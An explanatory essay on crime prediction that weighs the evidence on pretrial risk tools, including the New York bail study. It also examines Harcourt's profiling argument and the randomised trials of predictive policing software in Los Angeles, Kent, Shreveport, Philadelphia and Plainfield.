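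Many risk tools try to guide treatment by adding "needs", such as unemployment or antisocial attitudes, to fixed facts like age and criminal record. Barabas and colleagues object that developers choose these needs because they correlate with rearrest, which does not mean they cause it. They borrow an example from Prins and Reich in which heavy policing produces both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts rearrest, but therapy to reduce the resentment would not reduce the arrests. Conversely, if nearly everyone in the system is poor, poverty will not help predict which of them police will arrest again, even if it is a major cause of crime.

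This gap between prediction and intervention is logical and affects every kind of forecast. Its practical importance depends on how differently people respond to the same measure. In a Florida study that Barabas and colleagues cite, researchers matched similar defendants and found that electronic monitoring reduced new crime across all demographic groups, but least among violent offenders. A court that reserved monitoring for them because they seemed most dangerous might prevent less crime than it expected.

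A forecast is sometimes enough to make a decision. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the weather, so a person deciding whether to take it only needs to know whether it will rain. They think many policy problems are similar, while Wang and colleagues say they have found none where the best intervention could be chosen without studying causes. Detention before trial does not fit either view neatly. Unlike an umbrella, it changes the outcome, but it prevents a missed hearing whatever the defendant's reason would have been. If a judge's only options are jail and release, detaining the people at highest risk prevents the most missed hearings per cell. Detention's effects after the trial complicate this calculation. Barabas and colleagues cite research by Gupta and colleagues finding that high bail, which often leads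 to detention, increases reoffending in the long run.

A forecast also shows the most that help could achieve, because a 3% risk can't fall by more than three percentage points. Text messages are cheap enough to send to everyone, so a court doesn't need a score to decide who gets them. For something expensive, such as intensive supervision, it would want to know both who is at risk and who would respond.

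Zezulka and Genin propose predicting what would happen to each person under each available decision. That requires experiments or strong assumptions, and Wang and colleagues point out that following people long enough to measure results can take years. Barabas and colleagues favour randomised trials and would use machine learning to suggest which interventions to test. Such trials are uncommon. Barabas and colleagues cite a large survey which found that only 16% of evaluated interventions in American criminal justice had been tested in randomised experiments.

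### How targeting can increase crime

Bernard Harcourt, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that focusing on the group that offends more can increase total crime, even if police know exactly which group that is. Police have a limited number of officers, so when they watch one group more closely, they watch everyone else less. If the others respond more strongly to the change than the watched group does, total crime goes up.

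Suppose 2,000 drivers belong to group A and 8,000 to group B, and police can search 1,000 of them. When officers search at random, 10% of A and 5% of B carry drugs. Police then move 400 searches from B to A. Drivers in A hardly react, and the share carrying drugs falls to 9%. Drivers in B notice that police are searching them less, and their share rises to 6%.

| | Searches | Drivers carrying drugs | Successful searches |
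|---|---|---|---|
| Random: group A | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Random: group B | 800 | 400 | 40 |
| Random: total | 1,000 | 600 | 60 |
| Targeted: group A | 600 | 180 | 54 |
| Targeted: group B | 400 | 480 | 24 |
| Targeted: total | 1,000 | 660 | 78 |

The policy looks effective to police because successful searches rise by 30%, but drug carrying also rises by 10%. Barnes (2008), a legal scholar and statistician, reviewed the book in *Against Judgment* and considered this gap between successful searches and total crime a powerful criticism of the leading economic model of profiling. In that model, police search whichever group yields more drugs until the yields are equal. Barnes noted that officers who do this are maximising something other than public safety.

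Group A does not have to be unmoved by police for targeting to backfire, but being slightly less responsive than B is not enough. Let *c* be a group's offending rate and *e* the percentage by which offending falls when searches of that group rise by 1%. Starting from random searches, moving a few of them from B to A increases crime if

*e*<sub>A</sub> × *c*<sub>A</sub> < *e*<sub>B</sub> × *c*<sub>B</sub>

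Since A's offending rate is twice B's, *e*<sub>A</sub> has to be less than half of *e*<sub>B</sub>. In the example, targeting would have reduced crime if it had brought A's rate below 6%.

Whether real groups differ by that much is an empirical question that Harcourt could not answer. In *Minority Report* (2011) he wrote that "we have no idea about the comparative responsiveness of different groups to punishment". He thought it reasonable to guess that groups with more crime respond less, because most explanations for their higher offending also suggest that punishment will not deter them much. In *Harcourt contra divinationem* (2007), a review of Harcourt's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi gave poor job prospects as one such explanation. Shalizi concluded that there is no reason to think profiling helps in any of the controversial cases, but without measurements there is just as little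 reason to be sure that it does harm.

Economists and statisticians have replied that better use of data would solve the problem. Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, argued that profiling is always efficient if police implement it properly. This claim is easier to accept if proper implementation includes measuring how people respond to profiling, in which case police might do best to concentrate on a group with less crime. To measure those responses on the highways, Barnes proposed that police profile drivers on randomly chosen days, search at random on the others, and compare how each group's offending changed. Random searches would also help correct the feedback loop, another of Harcourt's concerns, in which police find most crime where they already look.

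Harcourt's argument is strongest against policing meant to deter crime. It is weaker against detention, because someone in a cell cannot rob a shop whether or not he fears punishment. A policy like Greenwood's would still be open to his argument, because it shortened sentences for robbers with low scores and could have weakened the deterrent for them. Harcourt also argues that even if punishment does not deter, concentrating it on one group damages that group's jobs and families, which leads to more crime.

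Harcourt opposed even forecasts that police and schools use to offer help. Chicago had begun giving mentors to young people it predicted were likely to become victims of gun violence. Harcourt called this the toughest case for him, but still objected because he thought taking resources from lower-risk youths would probably do more harm. His guess that high-risk people respond least is weaker here. In Swiss unemployment records, Zezulka and Genin found that job training tended to do more for workers at high risk of staying unemployed, who had been less likely to get places on the most effective courses.

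## The argument that prediction works and its use falls short

Since the 1950s, psychologists have repeatedly found that a simple formula usually forecasts what people will do at least as well as an expert does. Defenders of crime prediction start from this result. They accept that risk scores and crime forecasts are often wrong, but argue that judges and police officers, who have to guess anyway, are often wrong too. If courts and police forces have gained little from better predictions, defenders mostly blame how those institutions used them.

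### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In the mechanical method, an equation or table combines the facts by fixed rules. In the clinical method, an expert weighs them using judgment. Both methods can use the same facts, including test results and interviews. Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that the mechanical method did about as well as the clinical method, or better, in all but one, according to *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021).

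Larger reviews had similar results. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones. The mechanical method was substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A 2006 review of 67 studies by Ægisdóttir and colleagues found an advantage of 13% overall and 17% for violent or criminal behaviour, according to a summary from Palo Alto University. Consistency probably explains much of this advantage, since a formula always gives two people with the same record the same score.

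Sonja Starr, a legal scholar, objected in 2014 that there was "no persuasive evidence" that risk tools predict reoffending better than judges do. The average advantage was modest, and most of the studies came from other fields, such as medical diagnosis and business failure. When Viljoen and colleagues examined the research on offending, they found it surprisingly weak. Of the 46 studies of unaided judgement in the existing reviews, two thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had a high risk of bias. In many, clinicians had made no forecasts, and the researchers had treated decisions, such as whether to release a patient, as forecasts.

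*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025) pooled 31 studies that compared the two directly, covering 45,673 judgements of risk, and found the tools significantly more accurate. This makes it hard to argue that unaided experts are generally as accurate. But a judge at a bail hearing may have information that a tool does not use, so the comparison also has to be made in court.

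### Prediction policy problems

A better forecast is useful only if it helps someone decide. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued that for many public decisions a forecast is the main thing missing. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, in their example, needs only a forecast of rain, while an official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

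Their formula separates the two kinds of knowledge. Let *x* be the decision, *Y* the outcome and *π* the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

d*π*/d*x* = ∂*π*/∂*x* + (∂*π*/∂*Y* × ∂*Y*/∂*x*)

The first term is what the decision is worth if the outcome stays the same. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, so calculating this term requires a forecast of *Y*. The second term is what the decision achieves by changing the outcome, and calculating it requires knowledge of causes. This term is zero for an umbrella, which does not affect rain. A rain dance could only be valuable by causing rain, so its first term is zero.

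Kleinberg and colleagues used hip and knee replacement as an example. Patients take months to recover from the surgery, so it does little for those who die soon afterwards. Using the insurance records of 98,090 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010, they trained a model on two thirds of the patients to predict death between one and 12 months later. Among the remaining patients, about 44% of the 1% that the model rated riskiest died in that period, compared with 4.2% of all patients. Across the whole Medicare programme, giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also have delayed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Someone still has to decide whether that exchange is worthwhile, even with a good forecast.

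Bail comes closest to an umbrella problem when the judge can only choose between jail and release. When text reminders or other help are available, the critics' objection that the judge also needs to know about causes still applies.

### The New York bail study

The defenders' most influential evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). The researchers obtained records of 758,027 defendants who came before New York City judges for a release decision between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers predicted that risk. They often call missing court "crime", which makes their headline results easy to misread.

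Their model used the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. It consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees of yes-or-no questions built in sequence, each fitted mainly to the cases that the earlier ones predicted worst. The researchers tested it on 110,938 cases kept out of the training data. Its AUC was 0.707, almost the same as that of COMPAS in Lansing's study.

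An AUC can't show whether a model would improve on the judges, because that also depends on how well they already rank defendants by risk. If they ranked them perfectly, even an excellent model would be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked at whom the judges released. The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants.

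The judges might have had good reasons. Perhaps they thought jail so harmful that they accepted very high risks, or perhaps they could tell which defendants only looked risky on paper. These explanations are hard to test because the records show outcomes only for people whom judges released, the same selective labels problem that Burgess faced.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with gang tattoos. Suppose 100 young men have identical records, and a judge jails the 20 with gang tattoos and releases the other 80. Eight of the 80, or 10%, miss court. The tattoos are not in the data, so a model would give all 100 men a risk of 10%. If 12 of the 20 jailed men would also have missed court, the true rate is 20%, and a policy of releasing all such men would cause more missed hearings than the model predicts. (The numbers are invented.)

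To get round this, the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, the judge a defendant faced depended more or less on chance, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9%. The researchers started with these released defendants, whose outcomes were on record, and asked what would have happened if the court had also jailed the riskiest of them. They compared the results with what stricter judges had achieved by jailing more people:

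| Compared with the most lenient judges | Extra share of defendants jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| What stricter judges did | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Jailing as many people, riskiest first | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
| Jailing enough to match the judges' fall, riskiest first | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

If judges had released high-risk defendants only because they tolerated the risk, stricter judges would have jailed the next riskiest people first, but they didn't. All the additional people jailed by the second most lenient group of judges could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. This comparison would still be misleading if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risks that the data didn't show. To check, the researchers trained a model on defendants those judges had released and applied it to people released by stricter judges.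 It predicted their behaviour accurately, which suggests that the most lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting such risks.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a court that ranked every defendant by predicted risk. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges had jailed 264, and 113 of those they released missed court. Jailing the 264 with the highest scores instead would have cut missed hearings by 24.7%, to about 85. Or the court could have jailed only 154 people, 42% fewer, and kept missed hearings at 113.

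This second simulation releases some people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to assume that they would behave like released defendants with similar records. As a severe test, they assumed that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. They found that the reductions then shrink to about 14% for missed hearings and about 19% for detention, so the results are fairly robust to hidden information. The gains also persisted when the researchers kept black and Hispanic defendants' share of the jail population no higher than it was under the judges.

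The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, using no data on who later missed court. Jailing defendants in order of their predicted chance of being jailed gave better results than the judges' real decisions, with about half the gain of the risk model. This suggests that the judges did badly because facts outside the record, such as a defendant's manner in court, misled them more than helped them.

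### Limits of the simulation

The simulation assumes that judges do whatever the model recommends. Kleinberg and colleagues say that nobody can know the policy's real effect without trying it in court. Their own setting gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because New York judges already had a six-item checklist for predicting court attendance and seem to have given it only modest weight.

Money bail is another complication, because many of the released defendants had put up money that they would lose by missing court. Using their behaviour to predict that of newly released people assumes that the court would set an equally effective bail amount for each of them. The simulation also leaves out what detention does to a person's job or later offending.

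Judges may also care about things the model ignores, such as whether a defendant supports a family, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. They chose bail because the law limits what judges may consider there, and warned that predicting reoffending better than judges do would not show that a court could improve its sentences, because sentences have other aims too. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges value. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only where judges make such errors clearly improved results, but whether it should replace all their decisions depended on how one weighs detention against misconduct.

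The critics' best reply is that courts do not use this model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) of the Public Safety Assessment, which courts do use. In that study, the tool misclassified defendants more often than judges working alone and would have set cash bail more harshly than necessary. So although the New York study is strong evidence that judges ranked defendants badly, it gives little reason to think a county would gain by adopting an existing tool.

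Defenders can answer that the simpler methods behind most tools still have predictive value. In the New York data, an ordinary logistic regression also beat the judges, and the decision trees improved on its gains by only 25%. They can also blame how people use the recommendations. In a study of bail by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, though the other 10% did better.

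### Sergeants' guesses and police responses

The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe made a similar argument about policing, telling the National Academies workshop that "the comparison point is not no policing". He argued that people don't reject self-driving cars for sometimes crashing if human drivers crash more often. A sergeant's guesses about where to send officers have biases too, and nobody can inspect how he made them, so an imperfect algorithm may still be an improvement.

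This is the right comparison, but it does not show that the algorithm predicts better. According to the R Street Institute, police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that they learned little from their software that they did not already know. Ratcliffe himself cited a Swedish study in which past crimes alone predicted future ones nearly as well as a richer set of data. It may therefore be hard for an algorithm to do better than a sergeant with a map of last year's crimes.

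Ratcliffe also argues that predictive policing consists of a forecast and a response, and that the response matters more. In Philadelphia, he and his colleagues found that in the two weeks after a shooting, another shooting within 400 feet was 33% more likely than usual. The project failed to prevent these repeat shootings, mainly, he said, because the police were short of resources. On this view, a disappointing trial may mean only that too few officers went to the right place, or that they did nothing useful there.

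That may be true of many trials, but people can also use the argument to excuse any failure. An increase of 33% may also give police little to act on. If the usual chance of a shooting near a given spot in two weeks were 1%, it would rise to 1.33%, and police would have to guard about 75 shooting scenes for two weeks each to be near another shooting once. A critic could reasonably call that forecast weak for deciding where to send police, even if it is statistically sound.

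Trials can separate the two explanations. To test the forecast, police could respond in the same way at places chosen by software and places chosen by an analyst. To test the response, they could try different responses at places chosen by the same software, as Ratcliffe and his colleagues did in a later Philadelphia experiment. Property crime fell where police used marked cars, but the number of crimes was very small.

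### Open methods and closed products

In its 2026 review, the R Street Institute put predictive policing in an "adopt with caution" category and distinguished open methods from closed commercial products. It found credible support for risk terrain modelling, which maps the physical features that attract crime, and for focused deterrence, in which police directly warn a few people at high risk of violence while offering them help. It found the weakest results for secret commercial algorithms and for lists that police used only for enforcement.

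According to the institute, open methods help police choose a response. If a map links a cluster of robberies to poor lighting at a bus stop, police can have the light fixed, but a coloured box on a patrol map only shows them where to send a car. Evaluations in five American cities, including Newark and Kansas City, found that crime fell where police and their partners tailored measures to the places that risk terrain modelling had identified.

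But those programmes combined a forecast with extra work on the causes of crime, and that work may explain most of their success. The institute concedes that it is difficult to tell what an algorithm adds "beyond a well-drawn pin map". Openness is valuable because it lets outsiders check the method, but it has not been shown to make forecasts more effective. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own statistical model instead of buying a closed product, and a randomised evaluation found no meaningful fall in property crime.

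### The questions in dispute

Defenders and critics agree on more than they appear to. Both want randomised trials, and both accept that a good forecast can lead to a bad decision. Their remaining disagreement is partly about values, such as who should bear the burden of proof, and partly about six questions of fact. The answers to those questions may differ between courts and policing. For example, a court always knows when a released defendant misses a hearing, but police often never learn of a crime.

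| Question | What defenders expect | What critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| Do forecasts of places cut crime more than ordinary crime maps do? | Yes, if officers respond well | Little gain, even with a good response |
| Do lists of high-risk people help prevent violence? | Yes, if police offer help along with warnings | No, because police will treat the list as a list of suspects |
| How accurately can anyone predict reoffending? | Accurately enough to beat most judges | Too poorly to justify detaining people, whatever the data |
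| Do police records measure crime? | Well enough, especially reports from victims | They largely measure where police look |
| What happens when judges override a score? | They usually lose accuracy | They often correct for facts that the tool lacks |
| Do tools stay accurate in new places and later years? | Yes, with local checks and updates | Often not, and agencies fail to notice |

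## Whether forecasting where crime will happen reduces it

Police can reduce crime by patrolling the few small places where it clusters. It is much less clear that they reduce crime further when software picks the places. Officers patrolled forecast locations in field trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia, but none of the trials showed that the forecasts prevented more crime than an ordinary crime map would have.

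### How PredPol ranks places

PredPol's forecasts combine a place's usual crime rate with a temporary rise after each new crime. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published the version that Los Angeles police tested. It divides the map into boxes 150 metres on a side. The expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t* is

*λ*<sub>n</sub>(*t*) = *μ*<sub>n</sub> + Σ *θω* e<sup>−*ω*(*t* − *t*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>

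Here *μ*<sub>n</sub> is the background rate, estimated from the past year's crimes in that box. The sum is over earlier crimes in the same box, which happened at times *t*<sub>i</sub>. Each crime sets off *θ* more on average, and *ω* is the rate at which this effect fades.

Suppose box A normally has 0.010 burglaries a day, or about four a year, and box B has 0.020, or about seven. Let *θ* be 0.1, so that ten burglaries set off one more on average, and let *ω* be 0.1 per day, so that the effect halves roughly every week. Someone then burgles a house in box A (the numbers are invented):

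| Time | Daily rate in box A | Daily rate in box B |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the burglary | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Just after | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 7 days later | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 30 days later | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The burglary doubles the rate in A, but this only brings it level with B, and within days B is ahead again.

Nobody can observe which crimes are aftershocks, so the software estimates this. It starts with a guess at *μ*, *θ* and *ω*, and calculates the probability that an earlier crime set off each later one. If a second burglary happens in A after seven days, the aftershock part of the rate is 0.005 out of 0.015, so there is a one in three chance that the first burglary set it off. The software re-estimates *μ*, *θ* and *ω* from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. In Los Angeles it did this early each morning with the latest 365 days of records,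 and officers received a map of the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

An ordinary hot spot map only counts past crimes, so A would rank first on a map of the past week and B on a map of the past year. Risk terrain modelling could flag a third box because it contains a vacant building, even if no burglaries have been recorded there. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, analysts who used the method in Newark found that many serious assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

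### What patrols achieve without software

Hot spots policing concentrates police on the few small places where recorded crime clusters, with or without forecasts. The evidence that it reduces crime is fairly strong. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2012 review by the Campbell Collaboration, a research network, in which 80% of police efforts at hot spots led to noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. In an earlier Philadelphia trial, new recruits patrolled small high-crime areas on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and those areas had 23% fewer crimes than similar areas without the extra patrols. Spreading patrols at random has had a negligible effect.

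In practice, hot spots patrols seem to push only some of the crime elsewhere, and surrounding areas often benefit too. Offenders' own answers might suggest more displacement. When Summers and Rossmo (2019) asked more than 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past within a short time, about 63% said they would offend elsewhere or later, while 23% said they would abandon the idea until at least the next day.

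Predictive policing is hard to evaluate because extra patrols may reduce crime in the areas the software picks, even if its forecast is no better than a pin map of past crimes. A fair test requires equal patrols in the places the software picks and those another method picks.

### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues compared the algorithm with police crime analysts, who picked the same number of boxes each day. Analysts in Los Angeles mostly followed clusters of recent crimes, while the analyst in Kent, England, relied more on where known prolific offenders lived and spent their time.

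The researchers began with silent tests, in which officers did not see the forecasts and so could not affect the results. This was the only kind of test in Kent, so the Kent results concern accuracy alone. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes:

| Area | Random boxes | Analyst | Map of past 7 days | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.1% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 9.8% |
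| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.1% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 4.7% |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, and saved them 1.5 to 4 hours of work a day. But the analysts were easy to beat, since none of them did significantly better than a simple count of the past week's crimes, and 8% to 19% of their boxes were in places that had no crime during the trial.

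A map of the past year's crimes would have been a tougher comparison, since the algorithm also used a year of data. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on historical data in which statistical models beat maps of long-term hot spots, but they did not include such a map in these trials. It might have performed nearly as well as the algorithm. In Southwest Los Angeles, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were the same the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days. The predictions evidently depended mostly on each location's background crime rate, much of which an ordinary map can capture.

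In the field trials, officers patrolled the boxes in three Los Angeles divisions over 510 days in total. Each day the analyst and the algorithm both produced a map, and then a random draw decided which one the officers would get. The two maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers were told to spend their spare time in the boxes and do whatever they thought best there.

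The best-known result is that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week in each division. That figure compares an average amount of patrol in the boxes with none. Mohler and colleagues estimated it by checking whether days with more patrol time had less crime. Each 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes on days when the algorithm chose the boxes and 0.47 fewer on days when analysts did. The analysts' figure was not significantly different from zero. But the difference between the two figures is 0.51, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate) of about 0.67, so chance could easily explain why the algorithm seemed to do better.

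Patrol time was not random either. Officers visited boxes when they had no calls to answer, so quiet days may have had both less crime and more patrol, even if the patrols prevented nothing. The random draw offers a way round this problem, which is to compare all algorithm days with all analyst days. Mohler and colleagues did not report that test, but their crime counts allow a rough version:

| Division | Crimes per day, algorithm map | Crimes per day, analyst map |
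|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days, but chance alone could shift that figure by about six percentage points either way. So the algorithm may have prevented a few percent more crime than the analysts did, or no more than they did.

Five of the seven researchers had ties to PredPol. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded the company, and three others sat on its board of advisers. The other two worked for the police forces that ran the trials. The paper discloses the company ties, and random assignment limited how far anyone could tilt the results, but the researchers still chose the rival forecasts and the headline figure.

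Others have repeated the 7.4% figure without its context. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, presents it as the reduction compared with patrols directed by analysts. *Micro Places*, an evidence table from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, rates the study "very rigorous" and the practice "effective".

### Shreveport

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, came closer to directly testing forecasts against crime maps. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated the experiment for RAND in 2014. Police analysts had built a logistic regression that used past property crime, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season to estimate each block's chance of a property crime in the coming month. They coloured blocks orange if the chance was 40–60% and red if it was higher. Three randomly chosen districts used these maps for seven months, while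 three similar districts used conventional maps of recent crime clusters. Officers in both groups were paid overtime to patrol the places on their maps.

Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district with the forecasts and 24 without them, compared with the same months of the previous year. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so it is no evidence that the forecasts helped. But the trial could easily have missed a benefit. With only six districts and about 50 property crimes a month in each, crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to have a good chance of detecting it.

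The districts also responded to their maps in different ways. Monthly meetings to agree on tactics never took place. Two forecast districts, under one commander, sent pairs of officers to question people and canvass neighbours after each crime, while the third concentrated on drugs and truancy. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to just over 400 as officers went on leave and fewer volunteered. In the first four months, crime in the two districts with more intensive patrols fell 35% more than in their comparison districts. The difference later disappeared, and RAND warned that it could have been ordinary variation.

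Officers' comments suggest that the forecasts added little. Some said when shown new maps that they already knew where the hot spots were. The flagged blocks changed so little that analysts reran the model only once a month. Officers thought the value came from the patrols themselves, which gave them time to talk to residents and collect information. The forecast districts spent 6–10% less on patrols and analysis than the others, but this saving may just reflect their trouble finding officers.

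### Philadelphia and the problem of small numbers

Ratcliffe and colleagues asked a different question in Philadelphia in 2015, which was what police should do once they have a forecast. They used HunchLab, a commercial program that combined crime history and aftershock patterns with risk terrain features, such as the density of bus stops, and with census data on income and housing. Every day it picked three boxes, each 500 feet on a side, in each of 20 police districts. The researchers had randomly divided the districts into four groups of five:

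- Officers heard about the boxes at roll call.
- They heard about them, and a marked car patrolled only the boxes.
- They heard about them, and an unmarked car patrolled the boxes.
- Police had no access to the forecasts and carried on as usual.

The trial therefore compared patrols in forecast places with ordinary policing, and could not show whether HunchLab worked better than a simple map. The trial's design also limited the software. HunchLab had to select three boxes even in quiet districts, and it varied its selections slightly because officers in another city had found it boring to return to the same spots. None of the researchers had a financial interest in the program, though at least two worked for the police.

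For three months the cars patrolled during the day to prevent property crime. In the districts with marked cars, property crime in and immediately around the boxes was 31% lower than in the comparison districts. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. It amounted to only three crimes over three months in an average district, according to Ratcliffe's own summary, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*. Unmarked cars and roll-call briefings made no noticeable difference.

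The researchers then re-randomised the districts and tested the patrols against evening violent crime for three months. Violence was 24% higher in the marked-car areas and 56% higher in the roll-call areas than in the comparison areas. The five comparison areas had only 24 violent crimes between them, so this is not good evidence that the patrols caused harm.

According to the same summary, putting a marked car on three boxes in each of 21 districts, eight hours a day, might prevent 256 property crimes a year across the city, or one for about every 240 hours of patrol. The Los Angeles estimate implies one for about every 17 hours. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Mohler and colleagues counted only patrol time inside the boxes but included crime across whole divisions. Even so, the gap is wide enough to justify caution about both estimates.

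The Philadelphia trial had low statistical power, which is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, looked at the boxes alone, without the surrounding streets. Their rates imply that property crime occurred in the boxes on 15 of 450 district-days in the five comparison districts (90 days each), and on six of 450 in the marked-car districts. That is a fall of 60%, but the trial's power was only 14%, so if marked cars really did prevent 60% of crimes, a trial like this would still miss the effect about six times in seven.

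The title refers to Pope Francis's visit to the city that September, which interrupted the trial. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated whether a longer run or some other change would have helped:

| Change to the trial | Power |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Twice as many days | 14% |
| 15 marked-car districts instead of 5 | 24% |
| 23 districts in each group | 32% |
| Patrol areas 5 times larger | 36% |
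| Patrol areas 10 times larger | 63% |
| Patrol areas 15 times larger | 85% |

A longer trial would barely help because the researchers randomised districts, which differ in how much crime they have. If a group of five happens to include two unusually quiet districts, they will probably stay quiet however long the trial lasts. Larger prediction areas help because they contain more crime, but making them 15 times larger would cover about 0.4 square miles of each district and lose much of the precision that police were paying for.

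Taylor and Ratcliffe also looked for an effect across the whole of the marked-car districts. Property crime there dipped below its usual range during the trial, and Ratcliffe estimates in his summary that it was 3–8% lower than in the comparison districts. However, the dip on their graph starts before the patrols did, which they attribute partly to how they smoothed the data.

### What the 2024 review counted

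The 161 studies that Youngsub Lee described to the National Academies workshop come from *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, a review by Lee, Bradford and Posch (2024). Most of the 155 studies that used only past data tested a new forecasting model, and 130 of these 134 tests had favourable results. The reviewers suspect that researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

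They put the other six studies in their strongest categories because police or other agencies had acted on the data in the real world. They found some sign of effectiveness in five of the six, which sounds encouraging until one looks at what each study tested:

| Place | What happened | Did it test a forecasting model? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowell, Massachusetts | Officers worked on local problems at hot spots found from emergency calls | No |
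| Indianapolis | Police patrolled places ranked by social harm, including drug overdoses | Unclear |
| Philadelphia | Police patrolled boxes chosen by HunchLab | Yes |
| Nashville | Police stepped up visible enforcement at sites with many crashes and crimes | No |
| Cardiff | Police and others used hospital records to prevent violent injuries | No |
| Shreveport | Police patrolled blocks chosen by a regression model | Yes |

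Only two of the six studies that Lee, Bradford and Posch reviewed clearly tested a forecast of crime, and only Philadelphia's forecast came from commercial software. The reviewers mistakenly describe Philadelphia's 31% reduction as significant. The studies also vary in design, and the reviewers found no information about a comparison group for Nashville. They excluded models that use police crime data alone, which would explain why the PredPol trials are missing.

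They still concluded that it was too early to call this kind of policing effective. The projects in Lowell and Cardiff suggest that police can use data to reduce harm, but their gains came from finding existing problems and working on them.

### Plainfield and the trouble with hit rates

PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, seem to have been nearly worthless. The Markup compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crime reports. Each prediction named a type of crime, a box on the map and a police shift of just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100, under 0.5%, matched a reported crime. The match rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

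A low hit rate is inevitable when crimes are rare and the boxes are small, so these numbers are less damning than they sound. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of all types in one day. Many victims also never call the police, so some apparent misses may have been hits.

To judge the hit rate, one needs to know how often a random guess and a rival method would have been right. In a town with 700 boxes, two shifts a day and one burglary a day, a randomly chosen box and shift has a one in 1,400 chance of containing the burglary, or 0.07%. A program that is right 0.4% of the time is then almost six times better than chance. It is twice as good as a free map of last year's burglaries if the map is right 0.2% of the time, but no better if the map also reaches 0.4%. The Markup's article gives neither comparison for Plainfield.

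In the silent test in Southwest Los Angeles, the algorithm flagged 4,680 boxes over 117 days, and 46 crimes happened inside them. At most 1% of its boxes were right, so the headline about Plainfield, "right less than 1% of the time", would nearly fit a result that PredPol's founders present as a success. The result looked good because the analyst's boxes were right only about 0.4% of the time.

It is hard to persuade officers to use forecasts that hardly ever match a crime, even if the forecasts beat chance. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year of the software and $15,500 to extend the contract, but officials said they never used it to direct patrols. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the money might have been better spent on a mentoring programme for young people. In Elgin, Illinois, officers said they could make similar predictions from experience, and the company warned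 the department that its software might not work well in places with little crime.

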